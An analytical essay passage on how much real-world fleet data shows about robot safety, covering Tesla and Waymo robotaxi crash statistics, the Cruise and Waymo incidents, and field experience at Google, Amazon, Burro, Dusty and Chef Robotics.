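Tesla started to remove the monitors on 22 January 2026. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* gives the company's figures for the 3.1 million driverless miles from then until 18 October. Tesla reports zero for all three outcomes in the table and gives its own estimate of how many of each human drivers would have had over the same distance. The last column is e^(−λ), the chance that human drivers would have no crashes of a given kind if they were expected to have λ.

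| Outcome | Tesla | Expected from human drivers | Chance that human drivers would also have none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with an injury | 0 | 9.1 | 0.01% |
| Crash with an airbag deployed | 0 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| Pedestrian or cyclist hit | 0 | 0.52 | 59% |

The zero for pedestrians and cyclists is therefore almost uninformative. The zero for injuries is less impressive than it looks, because Tesla counts only crashes in which the robotaxi made the first contact. It leaves out, for example, a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and someone in the SUV went to hospital. Waymo would count that crash. The airbag result is stronger evidence, but it can't show which company is safer, because a fleet with Waymo's rate would average about 0.9 airbag crashes in 3.1 million miles and have a 41% chance of none.

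There is more data on minor crashes. Motorhead counts 24 driverless crashes in nearly 2 million miles through September, or roughly one every 80,000 miles. Monthly crashes rose from three in early summer to nine in August and six in September, but the fleet was also driving much more. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, an article written with AI, puts the median speed before impact at 1 mph across all 43 of Tesla's robotaxi crashes, with and without monitors.

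Crash counts also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. According to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*, NHTSA is examining reports that Tesla's robotaxis broke the speed limit near schools without hitting anyone.

### Whether more driving data goes with better safety

More driving data does not by itself put a company ahead. Waymo has a much better established safety record than Tesla, although *5 млн км без единой аварии* (2026) reports that Tesla's customers have driven more than 16 billion kilometres with Full Self-Driving, about 37 times the distance Waymo's cars have driven without a human driver. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, reports that Waymo also drives seven times as many robotaxi miles a week across the country, although Tesla overtook it in Austin for one week.

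The companies differ in many other ways, so that doesn't show that Tesla's data are useless. Waymo's cars carry radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, whereas Tesla relies on cameras. Waymo drives only on urban roads it has already mapped, a limit analysts raised in Quartz (2026). Tesla's robotaxis work in small parts of six metropolitan areas, mostly at low speed and away from motorways, and those in the San Francisco Bay Area still have a safety driver, according to Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027*. A customer using Full Self-Driving is supposed to take over before a mistake becomes a crash, so those 16 billion kilometres reflect the combined performance of the driver and the software.

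Comparing Waymo's cities with one another removes the differences in sensors and reporting rules.

| City | Driverless miles | Injury crashes per million miles | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | −87% |

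Austin has the lowest crash rate on less than a quarter of Phoenix's mileage, so the cars do not appear to be safest where they have driven most. Similarly, Suomela and colleagues found that varied data from other places could largely replace local data for sidewalk robots. But some cities are harder to drive in than others, and the rates for Austin and Atlanta come from only about 11 and 7 crashes. A fairer test would follow one city over time and compare software versions with and without data from that city.

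### Events too rare to meet on the road

Having only three serious crashes in 271 million miles is good for passengers, but it gives engineers very little to learn from. Waymo (2023) therefore cites reconstructions of fatal crashes and tests of collision avoidance in addition to its road data.

In reconstructions published in 2021, Waymo's researchers simulated 72 fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers in each crash with Waymo's software. When the software replaced the driver who had caused the crash, it avoided every crash. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82% of the crashes and made another 10% less severe. In the remaining cases, another vehicle hit the software-driven car from behind.

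Avoiding a crash that a drunk driver caused is a low standard. Waymo's researchers later compared the company's driving software with a model of a sober driver who is watching the danger. The software avoided 75% of the reconstructed fatal crashes, and the modeled driver avoided 62.5%. Both figures come from Waymo's own simulations and depend on how accurately the simulator reproduces crashes from police records.

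A reconstruction also covers only crashes that people have already had. In February 2026, Waymo described a new simulator meant to go beyond those. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a large, varied collection of videos, and generates matching camera and lidar data for scenes the fleet has rarely recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. The announcement included examples but no measurement of how much the simulator improves the driving. Like domain randomization, the method can only protect against events that someone thinks to request, and some past failures were harder to anticipate than these examples.

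### When the fallback was the problem

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Pulling over is usually a good way to reach the minimal risk condition, but here the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and did not detect the person under the car. Cruise recalled its 950 cars and changed the software so that they would remain stationary after a similar crash. In the recall filing, the company estimated that without the change, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver, so even twice that distance might not have included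 one such collision.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco and disrupted Waymo's service, even though its cars could handle an isolated dark light. The software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, and by Waymo's account the cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many requests arrived at once that the workers fell behind, and cars stood waiting in already congested streets until Waymo suspended the service.

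Such a queue grows quickly. If remote workers can answer 40 requests a minute and the cars send 100, after ten minutes 600 cars are waiting, and the next to ask will wait 15 minutes. Tests of one car at one dark traffic light would not have revealed the problem. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It has since begun sending the cars information about power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively.

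The same month, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars, in practice by updating their software, because they could drive past a stopped school bus while its red lights were flashing. In a case filmed in Atlanta, a car stopped and then drove around the bus. Waymo said the lights and the stop sign were not visible from the car's position. The Austin school district reported 19 violations since the start of the school year, including some after Waymo had updated the software in November.

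School buses are common, and Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by then, but that experience evidently didn't ensure that they obeyed this rule. Nobody was hurt, so none of the violations appears in the crash rates, which can be very low even when a fleet has a specific weakness. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* reports that Waymo had recalled more than 1,200 cars earlier that year because they could run into chains, gates and other barriers.

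The best-known crash of 2026 is almost the reverse of the Cruise case. In January, a child in Santa Monica ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, and a Waymo car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child. A car at 6 mph has about an eighth of the kinetic energy it has at 17 mph. Waymo estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, though that figure comes from its own model. A child running out from behind a parked car is a standard hazard, and the Waymo car probably hit the child because it had too little room to stop.

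After the collision, a remote worker in Michigan called emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The child reported minor injuries. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published this account, and NHTSA opened its own investigation.

Tesla's remote drivers are the more informative case for robustness. Motorhead found five crash reports in which a remote operator was steering the robotaxi when it crashed, three of them since Tesla began to remove the monitors. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took control. The software had therefore detected, or at least reacted to, a situation beyond its ability, and the stop had worked. Each of these crashes came afterward, when the operator had to drive through the difficult spot using the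 car's cameras.

Motorhead adds that none of more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, describes a remote operator driving. But those companies' remote staff advise the car rather than steer it, so the comparison can't show how often bad advice contributed to a crash.

### Offices, warehouses and fields

Outside driving, the best-documented attempt to learn from a working fleet is Google's. In 2023, its robotics researchers reported on 23 wheeled, one-armed robots that spent two years sorting rubbish in three office buildings. The robots went between waste stations and moved misplaced objects, such as a can in the compost, to the right bin.

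The researchers first trained the policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator, using software to make the images look more realistic. Robots then practised at stations in a "classroom", where people could set out difficult combinations of rubbish. Finally, robots worked at real waste stations in offices, and the results went back into training. Robots made 540,000 attempts in the classroom and 32,500 in the offices, so deployment accounted for less than 6% of the physical attempts.

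In a final classroom test that copied arrangements the robots had met in the offices, the system sorted about 84% of objects correctly. In use, it reduced the weight of misplaced rubbish in the bins by 40 to 50%. Performance improved as the data grew, but each stage built on the one before, so the result can't be credited to the offices alone. The researchers also learned from the offices what kind of rubbish to put in the classroom, which may have been more useful than the robots' sorting attempts in the offices.

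Amazon has far more data, but of a narrower kind. Its Robin arms use suction cups to lift packages from a pile and place them one by one for sorting. According to Amazon's engineers, the arms handle up to 6 million packages a day and had handled more than 2 billion in total. At first, the arms chose where to grip using rules engineers wrote. A later version uses a model trained on the outcomes of earlier warehouse picks to predict which grip is most likely to succeed. The packages vary enormously, but the arm, the lighting and the task stay much the same. Like the espresso trials, Robin is therefore good evidence that robots improve where they are used, but not that they improve elsewhere.

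Smaller companies mostly describe their experience instead of reporting measurements. Burro, for example, makes wheeled robots that carry loads alongside farm workers. NVCA's *The Philadelphia Robotics Company Helping American Farms Stay in Business* repeats Burro's claim to run the largest fleet of its kind. In *Simulation Didn’t Teach us This*, Sood (2026) draws on the company's eight years in the field to describe conditions that no simulation had predicted, such as sensor interference and constantly changing greenhouses.

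A GPS receiver calculates its distance from each satellite using the time the signal takes to arrive. Near a metal roof or a glass wall, the signal may arrive by reflection, an effect called multipath. If the reflected path is ten metres longer, the receiver overestimates the distance by ten metres, and the robot's position estimate shifts. A simulator that reports the true position, or adds random noise to it, will not reproduce this error, because multipath can shift the estimate in the same direction for as long as the robot stands beside the wall.

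In an earlier essay, Sood (2026), who co-founded Burro and leads its engineering, argues that the lessons for working outdoors are in the company's own data rather than the research literature. Robotics and Automation News (2025) also presents Burro's record of real-world variability as an advantage over competitors. Burro has an obvious interest in making this claim because it sells robots on the strength of its data, and neither account compares its robots with any trained in simulation. The testimony is credible as a list of things that went wrong, but it can't show that a better simulator would have missed them too.

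*What robot makers learn from the people using their machines*, published in The Infinite Loop by Nebius, describes similar surprises. Dusty Robotics makes a robot that prints building plans on concrete floors. Its engineers had scattered debris from building sites across their office and worn hard hats and gloves to test the robot. At an early site in San Francisco, the robot's Wi-Fi became unusably slow because of the many networks in a 30-storey residential building next door. On another site, a customer pointed out that the robot couldn't print near walls because its printer was in the middle.

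More training data would not have solved either problem. Dusty moved the printers to the edges of the robot and designed around the weak connection. Much of what companies call learning from the real world consists of people seeing a failure and changing the machine, the software or the procedure. Cruise and Waymo responded to their incidents in the same way. Field experience can therefore make robots more robust even if none of it enters the training data, so a fleet's improvement over the years is not by itself evidence about training.

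Chef Robotics, whose arms put portions of food into trays, uses its field data for training. Food melts, sticks and changes with temperature, which ordinary simulators reproduce badly. The company is training a neural network on recordings from its customers' production lines to predict how ingredients behave. It plans to use the network alongside a conventional simulator, so the field data would improve the simulation rather than replace it.

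### What a fleet never meets

Luis Rayas, chief technology officer at Chef, said that if people had to step in even 5% of the time, the robots would lose nearly all their advantage. A company in that position either fixes the robot or loses the customer, so its data increasingly come from places where the robots work well. This survivorship bias affects every fleet. Burro's eight years of data, for example, presumably contain less from farms that returned the robots than from farms that kept them.

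The effect on a crash rate is easy to write down. If a fleet drives a share q of its miles in each condition c and crashes there at a rate r, its recorded rate is

R = Σ q(c) × r(c)

The shares are different in a new city. Engineers can recalculate the average with the new shares if they know r for every condition. If the fleet has never driven in snow, q is zero for snow, and driving more miles in Phoenix will not supply the missing r. Waymo's weighting does not solve this problem, because it adjusts the human figures to match the places where Waymo drives, so the comparison measures how safe the cars are in those places.

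A fleet may also encounter a condition too rarely for its crash record to show how well it handles that condition. Only 113,000 of Tesla's 3.1 million driverless miles were in the rain. At the company's estimate of the average human rate, people would have about 0.3 injury crashes over that distance, so a good driver and a mediocre one would both probably have none.

Companies often withdraw their robots just when conditions become informative. Waymo responsibly suspended its service during the power cut, but this also ended the fleet's experience of dark streets. Companies also tend to expand into places that resemble the ones they already serve. The next four cities on Tesla's list are Las Vegas, Jacksonville, Phoenix and San Antonio, where its cars will get little experience of snow. A taxi fleet that doubles its mileage in the same few cities may gain as little as the sidewalk robots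 did from extra hours in the same places.

Test fleets with human drivers can go where the commercial service doesn't, but their crashes may end up in a different set of records. AutoGuide counts eight crashes of the Cybercab, Tesla's new two-seat robotaxi, up to September 2026. Four happened in the Austin service, all at 5 mph or less and without injuries. The other four involved test cars with a person at the wheel, including one at 53 mph on a highway in Philadelphia. Two of these four caused injuries. Tesla's count of zero injuries leaves out the test cars.
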